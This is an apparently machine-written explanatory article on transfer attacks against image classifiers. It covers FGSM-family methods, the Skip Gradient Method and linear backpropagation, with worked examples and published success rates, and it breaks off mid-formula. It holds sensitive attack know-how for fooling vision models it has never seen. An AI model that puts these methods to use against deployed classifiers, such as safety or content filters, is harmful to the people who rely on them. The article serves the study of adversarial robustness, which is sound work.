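# Changing gradients and surrogate models to make adversarial examples transfer: skip gradients, linear backpropagation, ghost networks and robust surrogates

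## How transfer attacks use a surrogate's gradient

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. For an image classifier, a network that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes, the alteration is usually a faint pattern spread over all the pixels. A person can still recognize a washing machine in the altered picture, but the classifier assigns the picture to the wrong class.

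Making such an image is routine for anyone who has the classifier's weights. They can use the weights to compute the gradient of the loss (a number that grows as the correct answer becomes less likely) with respect to the image, which shows whether to raise or lower each pixel's value. Many classifiers in use have private weights, however. In a transfer attack, the attacker instead computes adversarial examples on their own model, the surrogate model, and submits them to the target model, whose weights and gradients they cannot see. This can work because networks with different architectures and different training data often misclassify the same altered image, as Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) describe in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*.

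*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) reports that transfer attacks succeed between a few percent and almost 100% of the time, depending on the surrogate, the target model and the dataset. One line of research tries to raise this rate by changing how the surrogate computes its gradient, how its layers behave during the attack, or how it is trained.

### The attack setting

A transfer attack sends the target only the finished image, whereas some other black-box attacks send it thousands of images and use its outputs to craft the attack. The attacker needs a surrogate that has learned a similar task, and can train one on the target's dataset or on other data from the same distribution. The attacker could also train the surrogate on the target's outputs, but Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, considered this impractical for large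 datasets because it requires a huge number of queries and the target's full confidence scores.

An untargeted attack succeeds when the target gives any wrong class, while a targeted attack must make it give the class the attacker chose. On ImageNet, the collection of photographs in 1,000 classes used in most of these experiments, an untargeted attack may succeed just by making the target confuse two breeds of sled dog. Targeted transfer is much harder. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, found that targeted examples from the methods of the time almost never produced the chosen class on another network. A large share transferred only when they attacked several surrogates at once. Targeted attacks have since improved, but unevenly. A benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability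 on Image Classification*, includes nine that transform the image before each gradient computation. With the same surrogate and target, their success rates range from 2.8% to 79.4%.

The perturbation budget, epsilon (ε), caps the change to any single pixel value. Some papers state it on the 0 to 255 scale that image files use for brightness, while many rescale the values to run from 0 to 1, so a budget of 16 out of 255 becomes about 0.063. Sixteen is the usual choice for transfer experiments. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, kept to 16 or less because people see such changes as slight noise, if they see them at all. *Backpropagating Linearly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2020) instead gives its headline results at 0.05, or 12.75 out of 255. Dong and colleagues found that success against another network rises roughly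 in line with the budget, so success rates at 0.05 and 16/255 should not be ranked together.

The transfer rate is the share of adversarial examples made on the surrogate that a given target misclassifies, and it depends on which examples are counted. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, measured it in two ways on a pair of Inception-v3 networks (a Google image classifier) that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training images. With a one-step attack, the second copy misclassified 56% of the examples that fooled the first, and 52% of all the altered images. With an iterative attack aimed at the least likely class, the two rates were 13% and 32%. The 32% includes images that the second copy would get wrong without an attack, since Inception-v3 misclassifies about 22% of clean ImageNet pictures. Later experiments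 usually start from images that the models classify correctly, which removes most of this noise. The one-step results also show that an attacker who knows the target's exact architecture and trains an identical network still fails with close to half of the examples.

### From gradient to altered image

Goodfellow and colleagues began with a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of pixel values. If each pixel may change by at most ε, the most damaging change moves every pixel by exactly ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. The output then shifts by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 numbers, so tiny shifts add up to a large one. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) treats a deep network as if it were linear around the image x with correct label y, and puts the gradient of the loss J in the place of the weights:

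x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

A deep network is not linear over the whole budget, and the gradient at x may be a poor guide a little further on. The iterative version (I-FGSM, also known as the basic iterative method) therefore takes several steps of a smaller size α and recomputes the gradient before each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Clip{xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₜ, y))}

If a pixel has changed by more than ε, the clipping reduces the change to ε. The 2026 benchmark takes ten steps of 1.6/255, so a pixel that moves in the same direction at every step ends up exactly 16/255 from its original value.

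Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses the same update, and "projection" is another name for the clipping. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran it from random points inside the allowed region instead of from x itself. On two datasets of small images, different starting points led to altered images that were far apart but had nearly the same loss. A transfer attacker therefore can't use the surrogate's loss to predict which of these images another network would also misclassify.

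The momentum method (MI-FGSM) of Dong and colleagues keeps a running sum g of past gradients and takes the sign of that:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓJ(xₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

Dividing by the L1 norm (the sum of absolute values) gives every step's gradient the same total size. With μ = 0, the method reduces to I-FGSM. Setting μ = 1 weights all earlier gradients equally and gave the best transfer in the paper's tests. The targeted version of each attack replaces y with the chosen class and subtracts the step to lower the loss for that class.

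All these updates change the image using only signs, so doubling the surrogate's gradient doesn't change an FGSM step. A modified surrogate can alter such a step only by flipping the sign for some pixels. MI-FGSM is a little more sensitive to the gradient's values, because it adds them to a running sum before taking the sign.

### The gap between surrogate and target

In *Skip Connections Matter*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2020) used ResNet-152 as the surrogate and attacked it with ten steps of PGD at a budget of 16/255. The altered images fooled ResNet-152 99.9% of the time and Inception-v3 about 27% of the time. One-step FGSM on the same surrogate fooled them 72% and 26% of the time, so nine more gradient computations greatly improved the attack on the surrogate but raised success on Inception-v3 by only about one percentage point. The extra steps helped more against DenseNet-201, which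 also relies heavily on skip connections, raising success from 37% to 51%.

In other experiments, the additional steps made the attacks transfer less often. The first three rows of the table give untargeted success rates (in percent) from Dong and colleagues, and the last three give rates from the 2026 benchmark. Both studies used a budget of 16/255 and ten steps for the iterative attacks. ViT is a vision transformer, which has a different architecture from the other networks.

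| Surrogate → tested model | FGSM | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 → itself | 72.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Inception-v3 → Inception-v4 | 28.2 | 22.8 | 48.8 |
| Inception-v3 → ResNet-152 | 25.3 | 16.2 | 35.6 |
| ResNet-50 → itself | 49.2 | 99.6 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50 → Inception-v3 | 32.8 | 17.7 | 37.4 |
| ResNet-50 → ViT | 11.9 | 7.5 | 14.5 |

On every target in the table, the iterative attack does worse than a single-step attack, even though it nearly always fools the surrogate. Kurakin and colleagues saw the same pattern in 2016 and suggested, without testing it, that iterative attacks overfit to the surrogate's parameters. Adding momentum more than makes up the difference, but the attack from ResNet-50 still fails on over 60% of images against Inception-v3. Momentum changes only how the attacker uses the surrogate's gradient, and the attacker can also change the gradient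 itself.

### How the gradient travels back through the network

A network is a chain of layers. Write z₀ = x for the image and zᵢ for the output of layer i, up to the last layer L. By the chain rule, the gradient at the image is a product with one factor for each layer:

∇ₓJ = (∂z₁/∂z₀)ᵀ · (∂z₂/∂z₁)ᵀ · … · (∂z_L/∂z_{L−1})ᵀ · ∇J at z_L

Backpropagation evaluates the product from the right, starting with the gradient at the output and multiplying it by the derivative of one layer after another until it reaches the pixels. The derivative that the software applies at a layer is called that layer's backward rule. This rule doesn't have to match the layer's forward computation, so an attacker who runs the surrogate on their own computer can substitute a different one.

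Convolutions and fully connected layers contribute their weights to the gradient, and these are the same for every image. The activation functions between them are most often ReLUs, which pass positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero. The ReLU's derivative is 1 where the input was positive and 0 elsewhere, so in the backward pass it acts as a mask that removes the gradient at every unit that was off and leaves the rest unchanged. *A Theoretical View of Linear Backpropagation and Its Convergence* (2021) writes a plain network as weight matrices with activation functions between them. In that form, each mask is a separate factor of the gradient that one can remove without changing the weights.

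Max-pooling, which shrinks a grid of values by keeping the largest in each small window, deletes still more of the gradient. If a two-by-two window holds 3, 7, 1 and 5, the layer outputs 7, and the backward pass sends the whole gradient to the position of the 7 and none to the other three. Wang, Tong and He (2023) point out in *Rethinking the Backward Propagation for Adversarial Transferability* that when windows of this size do not overlap, three quarters of the entries in the derivative are zero.

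These zeros are correct for the surrogate when the change to the image is very small. A ReLU unit with an input of −1 outputs 0, and it still outputs 0 after any small enough change, so the change can't affect the loss through that unit. But an attack that changes pixels by 16/255 may turn some of these units on, and the target has different hidden units, which may be on for the same images.

Residual networks such as ResNet-152 add another structure. Each residual block computes

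zᵢ₊₁ = zᵢ + fᵢ₊₁(zᵢ)

where f stands for the residual module, a few layers with their own weights and ReLUs, and the bare zᵢ arrives by the skip connection, a path that carries the block's input to its output unchanged. The derivative of the block is 1 + f′, with the 1 standing for the identity. For three blocks in a row, the product (1 + f₃′)(1 + f₂′)(1 + f₁′) multiplies out into eight terms. Each term is one route for the gradient: one route uses only skip connections, one passes through all three modules, and six mix the two. Every further block doubles the number. Ordinary backpropagation adds up all the routes at full weight, and the Skip Gradient Method of Wu and colleagues begins by questioning that weighting.

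### A network small enough to work by hand

A single residual block with two pixels and two hidden units shows all of this except the pooling. Let the image be x = (1, 1). The residual module multiplies x by a matrix A, applies a ReLU, and multiplies by a matrix B, with rows written in brackets:

A = [[1, −2], [1, 1]], B = [[1, 2], [0, 0]]

The hidden values are a = Ax = (1 − 2, 1 + 1) = (−1, 2). The ReLU turns them into (0, 2), and B turns those into (4, 0). Adding the skip connection gives the block's output:

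z = x + B · ReLU(a) = (1, 1) + (4, 0) = (5, 1)

Let the loss be z₁ − z₂, which is 4 here. An untargeted attacker wants to push it up.

The gradient of the loss at z is (1, −1). It reaches the image by two routes:

- The skip connection delivers it unchanged, as (1, −1).
- In the residual module, the transpose of B turns (1, −1) into (1, 2), one number for each hidden unit. The first unit was off, so the ReLU mask (0, 1) deletes its 1 and leaves (0, 2). The transpose of A turns that into (2, 2).

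The sum is the ordinary input gradient, (1, −1) + (2, 2) = (3, 1), with signs (+, +). FGSM with a step of 0.1 therefore moves the image to (1.1, 1.1). The hidden values become (−1.1, 2.2), the output becomes (5.5, 1.1), and the loss rises from 4 to 4.4. This increase of 0.4 equals the gradient's prediction, 0.1 × (3 + 1), because no hidden unit switched on or off during the step.

For the second pixel, the skip connection contributes −1 and the residual module +2, so the module determines the sign. The 1 that the mask deleted did not affect the result. A modest change to a route's weight, or to the mask, would move the second pixel in the opposite direction.

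### Three places to change a surrogate

An attacker can change only the backward rule. The surrogate then classifies every image as before, and in the small example the output stays at (5, 1) and the loss at 4. But the vector that reaches the pixels is no longer the true gradient of that loss. The attacker might multiply the residual module's (2, 2) by a fraction, or replace the mask (0, 1). Linear backpropagation does the latter. It runs the network forward as usual, then propagates back as if chosen ReLUs were absent. Such methods need no training and work on any downloaded network with the right kind of layer.

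Changing the layers while the attack runs affects the forward computation too. Ghost networks do this by applying dropout, which sets randomly chosen internal values to zero, or by scaling the skip connections by random factors. In the small example, switching off the second hidden unit changes the output from (5, 1) to (1, 1), while multiplying the skip connection's x by 0.9 instead changes it to (4.9, 0.9). In either case, backpropagation computes the correct gradient of a slightly different network. Each new random draw gives another network without changing the stored weights.

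Finally, the attacker can change the trained weights, which in the example means new matrices A and B. Before the attack starts, the attacker trains a surrogate on adversarial examples, steers it towards weights where small changes barely raise the loss, or trains it on another network's predicted probabilities instead of hard labels. The forward pass and backward rule can then stay standard, but the attacker has to train, or at least fine-tune, a network. The 2026 benchmark of Wang and colleagues groups these methods differently, with altered backward rules and retrained surrogates together in a "model-related" class and ghost networks under ensembles. By default, it runs the methods in both classes on top of MI-FGSM, so the rates it reports for a changed surrogate already include the benefit of momentum.

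## Weighting skip connections over residual modules

Wu and colleagues first experimented with ResNet-18, which has eight residual blocks, changing only how the gradient passed back through the last three. They used I-FGSM to make adversarial examples on this network from 5,000 ImageNet images, with a perturbation limit of 16/255, and tested them on VGG19, which has no skip connections. The transfer rate rose from 52.52% to 62.10% when the gradient passed back through the last two blocks only by their skip connections. Sending the gradient through all three residual modules gave the worst result.

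So an attacker can do better against a network they have never seen by discarding part of a correct gradient. But success falls again if the gradient uses only skip connections, as Wang, Mo and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Adversarial Transferability of Generalized "Skip Connections"*, a longer follow-up by several of the same researchers. The Skip Gradient Method (SGM) therefore shrinks the contribution of every residual module instead of deleting a few.

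### A decay factor for each residual module

SGM multiplies the gradient by a decay factor γ, greater than 0 and at most 1, each time it passes back through a residual module. The skip connection keeps its full weight, so the derivative of a block changes from 1 + f′ to 1 + γf′. For three blocks the product becomes

(1 + γf₃′)(1 + γf₂′)(1 + γf₁′) = 1 + γ(f₁′ + f₂′ + f₃′) + γ²(f₂′f₁′ + f₃′f₁′ + f₃′f₂′) + γ³f₃′f₂′f₁′

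A route through k residual modules now has the weight γᵏ. With γ = 0.5, the route through all three modules counts for an eighth of what it did before, and the route that uses only skip connections counts in full. For L blocks, the attacker computes

g = (1 + γf₁′)ᵀ · (1 + γf₂′)ᵀ · … · (1 + γf_L′)ᵀ · ∇J at z_L

and carries g back to the pixels through whatever layers precede the first block. The result takes the place of the gradient in FGSM, PGD or MI-FGSM, and γ = 1 restores the ordinary attack. SGM needs no extra forward or backward passes.

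In the expanded product, a route's weight depends on how many modules it passes through, so a route through only the first module and a route through only the last both have the weight γ. This doesn't support the claim by Wu and colleagues that the decay accumulates during backpropagation and so affects the lower modules more often.

ResNet-50 has 16 residual blocks and therefore 2¹⁶, or 65,536, routes. Suppose that every module passes the gradient on exactly as strongly as the skip connection beside it. The number of routes through k modules is the binomial coefficient C(16, k), so these routes together have the weight C(16, k) · γᵏ, and the weighted mean number of modules on a route is

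16γ / (1 + γ)

This gives 8 modules for ordinary backpropagation (γ = 1), about 5.3 at γ = 0.5 and about 2.7 at γ = 0.2. The single route that avoids every module has 0.0015% of the total weight at γ = 1 and 5.4% at γ = 0.2.

Real modules pass on less of the gradient than that. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, sent gradients back along single random routes through a 54-block network. The size of the gradient reaching the input fell roughly exponentially with the number of modules on the route. More than 95% of the routes pass through 19 to 35 modules, yet routes longer than about 20 modules contributed almost nothing. Ordinary backpropagation therefore already gives more weight to short routes, and SGM does so more strongly. If each module passes on a fraction r of the gradient, SGM replaces r with γr. With 16 blocks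 and r = 0.25, a value chosen only for illustration, the mean route length falls from 3.2 modules to about 0.8 at γ = 0.2.

### A worse direction on the surrogate

In the two-pixel network worked through earlier, the skip connection contributed (1, −1) to the gradient and the residual module contributed (2, 2). SGM with γ = 0.2 gives

(1, −1) + 0.2 · (2, 2) = (1.4, −0.6)

The gradient's sign at the second pixel has flipped, so an FGSM step of 0.1 now moves the image from (1, 1) to (1.1, 0.9). The hidden values become (−0.7, 2), and the block outputs (5.1, 0.9). The loss rises from 4 to 4.2, whereas the ordinary step raised it to 4.4. Any γ above 0.5 would have left both signs unchanged, and therefore the FGSM step as well.

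For small enough steps, SGM cannot raise the surrogate's loss more than the ordinary gradient does, because following the signs of the true gradient raises the loss most when each pixel's change has the same cap. The attacker accepts a smaller increase in the surrogate's loss in the hope of a larger one on other models. Suppose the target's loss is x₁ − x₂, which is the surrogate's loss without the residual module. The ordinary step leaves it at 0, and the SGM step raises it to 0.2. But SGM can also do worse on the target: if the target's loss is 2x₁ + 2x₂, whose gradient matches the module's part of the surrogate's gradient, the ordinary step adds 0.4 and the SGM step adds nothing.

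On real networks with realistic budgets, the attacker loses less success on the source network than this example suggests. One-step FGSM at 16/255 fooled ResNet-152 itself 71.5% of the time, and adding SGM raised this to 76.9%. On DenseNet-201 the rate rose from 81.5% to 87.7%. When Wu and colleagues varied the budget, the ordinary gradient worked better only below about 2/255. With larger steps, the reweighted gradient fooled even the source network more often. With ten PGD steps, both gradients fooled ResNet-152 on about 99.9% of images.

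### Backward hooks in practice

A backward hook is a function that a deep-learning library runs whenever a gradient passes a given layer, and it can return a changed gradient. The PyTorch code that Wu and colleagues published attaches these hooks to ReLUs, because the skip connections contain no ReLUs. In ResNet blocks that shrink the grid of values, a convolution replaces the identity on the skip connection, and the code leaves the gradient through this convolution at full weight. In a DenseNet, where each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its group, the hooks act in every group.

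When hooks are placed on ReLUs instead of whole modules, the factor each hook applies depends on the number of ReLUs in the module. A module in ResNet-18 or ResNet-34 has one ReLU between two convolutions, so a single multiplication by γ is enough. ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 use "bottleneck" modules, which have three convolutions with two ReLUs between them. To give such a module a total weight of γ, each hook has to multiply by √γ, or about 0.447 for γ = 0.2. Multiplying by 0.2 at both ReLUs would give the module a weight of 0.04. Standard ResNets have another ReLU after the skip connection and the residual module are summed, and a hook there scales the gradients through both equally.

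An implementer may also want to rescale the gradient between blocks to keep its values from becoming too small in a deep network. Rescaling the whole gradient does not affect the attack, but rescaling only the residual module's share would change the balance between the module and the skip connection. *Backpropagating Linearly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples* rescales the module's share to offset a side effect of removing ReLU masks, and reports that adding SGM improves transfer further.

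The instructions for the published code recommend γ = 0.2 for ResNet-152 and 0.5 for DenseNet-201, but the two example commands have the network names swapped. With the right settings, Wu and colleagues' rerun gave 81.0% from ResNet-152 to VGG19 and 82.6% from DenseNet-201, close to the 79.9% and 82.7% in the paper.

### Results on ImageNet

The main experiments used five ResNets with 18 to 152 layers and three DenseNets with 121 to 201 layers as surrogates. Of the ten targets, seven had ordinary training and three had a form of adversarial training. Wu and colleagues selected 5,000 validation images that all the surrogates classify correctly, set the perturbation budget to 16/255 and repeated each attack with five random seeds. They did not require the Inception and VGG targets to classify the clean images correctly, so the success rates on those targets include some mistakes that the targets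 would have made without an attack. These mistakes raise the rates for the plain attack and SGM equally, so the differences between the two attacks are more reliable than the rates themselves.

Ten steps of PGD on ResNet-152 produced adversarial examples that fooled Inception-v3 on 26.6% of images, and SGM with γ = 0.2 raised this to 57.2%. Against VGG19, the rate rose from 45.0% to 79.9%. SGM helped the single-step attack FGSM much less, raising its success rate against Inception-v3 from 25.7% to 29.4%, again with ResNet-152 as the source model.

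The next table shows the effect of adding SGM to stronger base attacks, with DenseNet-201 as the surrogate and γ = 0.5 for the PGD row. "Diverse inputs" means the attacker randomly resizes and pads the image before computing each gradient. SENet-154 is a large convolutional network that was among the most accurate of its time. Each cell gives the success rate in percent without and with SGM.

| Base attack | Inception-v3 | SENet-154 | Inception-ResNet-v2 |
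|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 36.0 → 65.5 | 39.8 → 72.0 | 25.9 → 55.0 |
| Momentum | 59.6 → 81.5 | 64.4 → 81.5 | 50.1 → 68.4 |
| Diverse inputs | 60.0 → 77.7 | 61.8 → 82.7 | 49.0 → 69.2 |
| Momentum + diverse inputs | 76.7 → 85.7 | 79.8 → 89.9 | 71.1 → 80.5 |

Adding SGM to PGD raises the success rate against Inception-v3 by 29 percentage points. Adding it to the combined attack raises the rate by only 9, partly because that attack has fewer failures left to convert. SGM turns 46% of PGD's failures into successes and 39% of the combined attack's, so most of its benefit is separate from that of momentum and input changes.

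SGM's larger perturbations may account for some of its advantage over PGD, but they can't be the main reason. All the attacks obey the same cap per pixel, but the root-mean-square change, which averages over all pixels, was 7.71 brightness levels for SGM and 6.29 for PGD. Momentum changes the pixels by 12.55 levels, yet it transfers less often than SGM from ResNet-152 to every other ordinarily trained target.

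The three defended targets were trained on adversarial examples made on other networks, a method called ensemble adversarial training. The attacks on them ran for 20 steps. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, PGD fooled the defended Inception-v3 trained with three other networks on 12.5% of images, and SGM fooled it on 31.6%. The translation-invariant attack, which smooths the gradient to imitate averaging over shifted copies of the image, reached 45.4% without SGM and 52.6% with it. Wu and colleagues say ResNet-152 is the better surrogate against these defences, but in their results this holds only for attacks that include the smoothing. SGM alone did better with DenseNet-201 as the surrogate, at 41.5%.

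SGM also helps an attacker who already uses several surrogates. An attack with diverse inputs that used ResNet-34, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-201 together fooled Inception-v3 on 87.5% of images, and adding SGM raised this to 93.1%.

Wang, Mo and colleagues later repeated the comparison with ResNet-50, γ = 0.6 and newer base attacks. SGM raised the success rate of one of the strongest attacks based on image transformations from 57.2% to 72.4% against SENet-154. It also improved targeted attacks, which ran for 300 steps. The success rate of one that directly raises the score of the chosen class rose from 47.3% to 65.9% against SENet-154. Networks that had undergone conventional adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples made on itself, were much harder to fool. Against one such network, PGD succeeded on 21.3% of images without SGM and 22.4% with it.

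### Choosing gamma

For a ResNet-152 surrogate, lowering the decay factor γ from 0.5 to 0.2 raised the share of images that fooled Inception-v3 from 44.8% to 57.2%, with all other settings unchanged. Wu and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 1.0 and found that transfer kept improving for ResNets as γ fell to 0.2, but peaked at about 0.5 for DenseNets.

An attacker cannot tune γ on the target without submitting many images to it, but can tune it on any second network they hold. Examples made on DenseNet-201 and tested on VGG19 work best at γ = 0.5, which is also the best value against SENet-154. In these experiments, the best value depended on the surrogate and hardly at all on the target. Wang, Mo and colleagues found the same with more recent targets, and the best value for ResNet-50 was again near 0.2. When attacking with several surrogates at once, Wu and colleagues chose γ for each one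 by testing it on another surrogate in the group.

They explain the drop at very small values of γ by a loss of high-level information about the class. In the formula, every factor 1 + γf′ approaches 1 as γ approaches 0, so the gradient at the first block becomes a copy of the gradient at the last. ResNets average the last block's values over the whole picture before classifying it, so the gradient starts out identical at every position in the grid. It comes to depend on what is where in the picture mainly through the residual modules. Without them, only the ReLUs after the sums and the few convolutions on the skip connections can have this effect. In the two-pixel network, the gradient approaches (1, −1) for every image.

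The best values of γ do not seem to correspond to one ideal route length. A value of 0.2 works well for both ResNet-50, which has 16 blocks, and ResNet-152, which has 50. Under the equal-strength assumption, routes then pass through a mean of 2.7 modules in ResNet-50 and 8.3 in ResNet-152. For now, γ has to be found by trial, and a comparison that uses a poor value would underrate the method considerably.

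### Do more skip connections mean more transfer?

Wu and colleagues conclude that surrogates with more skip connections produce more transferable examples. They base this on attacks from all eight surrogates against Inception-v3, with γ = 0.5. The table gives the success rates, in percent, for the ResNet surrogates.

| Surrogate | Residual blocks | PGD | PGD with SGM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 8 | 23.2 | 28.9 |
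| ResNet-34 | 16 | 24.4 | 43.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 16 | 22.8 | 36.7 |
| ResNet-101 | 33 | 23.0 | 38.4 |
| ResNet-152 | 50 | 26.6 | 44.8 |

The three DenseNets, which have many more skip connections, reached 57.4%, 60.5% and 65.5% with SGM, in order of depth. Wu and colleagues compare only networks of the same type, and they treat ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 as a separate type from the three bottleneck networks. Within each type, the rate with SGM rises with the number of skip connections.

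However, each added skip connection comes with an added residual module, so the surrogates also differ in depth, and any of these changes could be responsible. ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 have the same number of blocks, yet their success rates with SGM differ by almost 7 points. ResNet-34 also beats ResNet-101, which has twice as many blocks, and comes within 1.4 points of ResNet-152, which has three times as many. Without SGM, the number of blocks makes little difference. It quadruples from ResNet-18 to ResNet-101, while the success rate of PGD stays between 22.8% and 24.4%. The DenseNets transfer better even under plain PGD, but they connect their layers differently from the ResNets.

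The pattern also depends on the target. Against VGG19, the attacks without SGM became clearly less successful as the ResNet surrogate grew from 18 to 152 layers. Wu and colleagues suspect that this is because shallow targets resemble shallow surrogates, an explanation that does not depend on skip connections. Isolating the effect of skip connections would require training networks of equal depth with different numbers of them, which neither SGM study did.

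The data support a narrower claim, that SGM helps more in networks with both short and long routes. ResNet-18 gained less than 6 points, while the DenseNets gained 27 to 30. An identity connection may not be essential, though, since Wang, Mo and colleagues also improved transfer from Inception-v3, which has parallel branches of different lengths but no skip connections.

### Why the shorter routes transfer

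Wu and colleagues attribute the method's success to low-level information. Early layers respond to simple patterns such as edges and textures, and skip connections pass these responses to later layers largely intact. A route with few modules is a shallow computation on the image. If different networks detect similar simple patterns and combine them differently, a perturbation that disrupts those patterns should affect many networks.

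The 2020 experiments are consistent with this account but do not test it. They show that reducing the modules' share of the gradient improves transfer, but they do not measure which features the perturbations disturb. The gradient also starts from the class scores on every path, including the skip-only one, so the path alone is not enough reason to call it low-level.

Wang, Mo and colleagues examined the features more directly with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image to show which pixels influence the network. They applied it to four images that DenseNet-121 and other networks classify with high confidence. As γ fell from 1 to 0.5, the highlighted regions spread from small patches to larger parts of the picture, and they concluded that SGM moves perturbations from local to global features. On one image, ResNet-50's confidence in the correct class fell from 41%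 to nearly zero over the same range of γ. These confidence figures confirm the earlier finding, from thousands of images, that smaller values of γ transfer better, but they do not show that the wider spread is the cause. "Global" also does not mean "low-level", since an edge is a low-level feature but occupies very little of a picture.

*Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022) offers a rival explanation, arguing that SGM produces perturbations with smaller interactions. An interaction is the joint effect of several pixel changes beyond their separate effects. A perturbation that relies on a precise combination of changes may fail on a network that responds to the combination differently. The paper extends this argument to SGM by analogy, treating the decay factor as a kind of dropout applied to the gradient.

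Although γ is a fixed number, SGM is exactly equivalent, on average, to applying dropout to the residual modules during the backward pass. Suppose the attacker keeps each module with probability γ, independently of the others, and deletes the rest. A route through k modules survives with probability γᵏ, which is its weight in SGM. One SGM backward pass therefore gives the same gradient as the average over these random deletions. This follows from the formula, whether or not the claim about interactions is right.

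The averaging may help because no single module can dominate the result. Veit and colleagues found that residual networks tolerate some thinning in the forward pass. In a network trained on CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes), they could delete almost any one of the 54 modules without a noticeable loss of accuracy, and deleting ten left the error rate at around 20%. Deleting one layer from a VGG network reduced its accuracy to chance. But the residual network's error kept growing as they removed more modules, so it would probably classify badly with four in five removed, which is what γ = 0.2 corresponds to. SGM avoids this problem because it thins only the backward pass. The derivatives of the remaining modules still come from a forward pass through the complete, accurate network.

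## Linear backpropagation through activation functions

SGM changes how much of the gradient each residual module passes back, but it keeps the ReLU masks inside the module. Linear backpropagation (LinBP) removes those masks. This doesn't require skip connections, so LinBP also works on plain networks such as VGG-19. The idea comes from an early hypothesis about why adversarial examples transfer.

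### The linearity hypothesis

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they behave largely linearly, whereas earlier explanations had blamed their extreme nonlinearity. Designers choose units such as ReLUs because they are linear over wide ranges and easy to train, but tiny changes to many pixels can easily shift the output of a linear function. The direction of the change then matters more than the exact endpoint. When they moved an image of a handwritten digit along the FGSM direction, the class scores changed almost linearly, and the wrong answer stayed the same over a wide range of step sizes.

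Different networks also tend to give the same wrong class. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that this happens because the networks all resemble the linear classifier that one would get from the same training data. They tested this by making adversarial examples on a deep network and giving them to a shallow softmax classifier, which is linear apart from the final conversion of scores into probabilities, and a shallow radial basis function network, whose response fades with distance from a learned centre. On images that both the deep and the shallow network got wrong, the softmax classifier chose the deep network's wrong class 84.6% of the time, and the radial basis function network chose it 54.3% of the time. They acknowledged that the hypothesis does not explain every mistake that transfers.

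The hypothesis claims both that networks are nearly linear and that their linear parts are similar. A peer reviewer of *Backpropagating Linearly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples* pointed out that Goodfellow and colleagues used linearity mainly to explain why adversarial examples exist, and attributed transfer to networks learning similar functions. An attacker needs both claims to hold, because making a surrogate more linear helps only if it shares the remaining linear part with the target.

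### Removing ReLUs from the surrogate

Yiwen Guo, Qizhang Li and Hao Chen tested this in *Backpropagating Linearly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples*. They took a VGG-19 network that classified 93.34% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, removed all the ReLUs from its last two blocks and fine-tuned the result. As fine-tuning progressed, they used the current version as a surrogate to attack a wide ResNet (WRN), a ResNeXt and a DenseNet, with a budget of 0.03 (7.65 out of 255). They call this procedure linear substitution.

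Deleting the ReLUs damaged the network's accuracy, so it needed fine-tuning. The last blocks of VGG-19 are therefore not close to a single linear function that applies to every image. A ReLU network is exactly linear in a small region around almost any image, but the weights of that linear function differ from region to region.

After a single epoch (one pass through the training data), the linearized network was a better surrogate than the original. Its I-FGSM examples transferred best at around 80 epochs, just after a scheduled cut in the learning rate. They transferred less well with further training, which Guo and colleagues attribute to overfitting, but still better than examples from the original network.

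A network with the same ReLUs removed but trained from scratch ended with similar transfer to the three targets, so the gain does not depend on weights inherited from the original. Inherited weights did matter when the target was the original VGG-19, which adversarial examples from the network trained from scratch fooled only about as often as the other targets. In another variant, Guo and colleagues froze the unmodified lower layers and fine-tuned only the linear ones. Transfer improved at first but eventually fell below that of the original network.

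The table gives success rates in percent at a budget of 0.03. The "best epoch" row uses the point in fine-tuning that transferred best, which a real attacker would not know.

| Source of the gradient | FGSM → VGG-19 itself | FGSM → WRN | I-FGSM → VGG-19 itself | I-FGSM → WRN | I-FGSM → DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original VGG-19 | 66.7 | 39.5 | 100.0 | 64.3 | 61.9 |
| Linearized, no fine-tuning | 45.0 | 28.7 | 90.9 | 76.7 | 75.0 |
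| Linearized, best epoch | 82.3 | 55.4 | 99.7 | 91.4 | 90.4 |
| LinBP | 92.5 | 55.6 | 100.0 | 91.6 | 89.9 |

Without fine-tuning, the linearized network was a worse surrogate for FGSM and a better one for I-FGSM. Guo and colleagues explain the mixed result as a trade-off. Removing more ReLUs makes the surrogate more linear, which helps transfer, but also less accurate, which makes its gradients less like those of the targets.

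### Linear only in the backward pass

LinBP avoids the loss of accuracy by keeping every ReLU in the forward pass and ignoring some of them in the backward pass. Write a plain network with L layers as

f(x) = W_L · σ(W_{L−1} · … · σ(W₁x))

where σ is the ReLU. Let Mᵢ be the mask of layer i, a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off. The ordinary gradient is

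∇ₓJ = W₁ᵀM₁ · W₂ᵀM₂ · … · W_{L−1}ᵀM_{L−1} · W_Lᵀ · ∇J at f(x)

LinBP drops the masks from layer k onwards:

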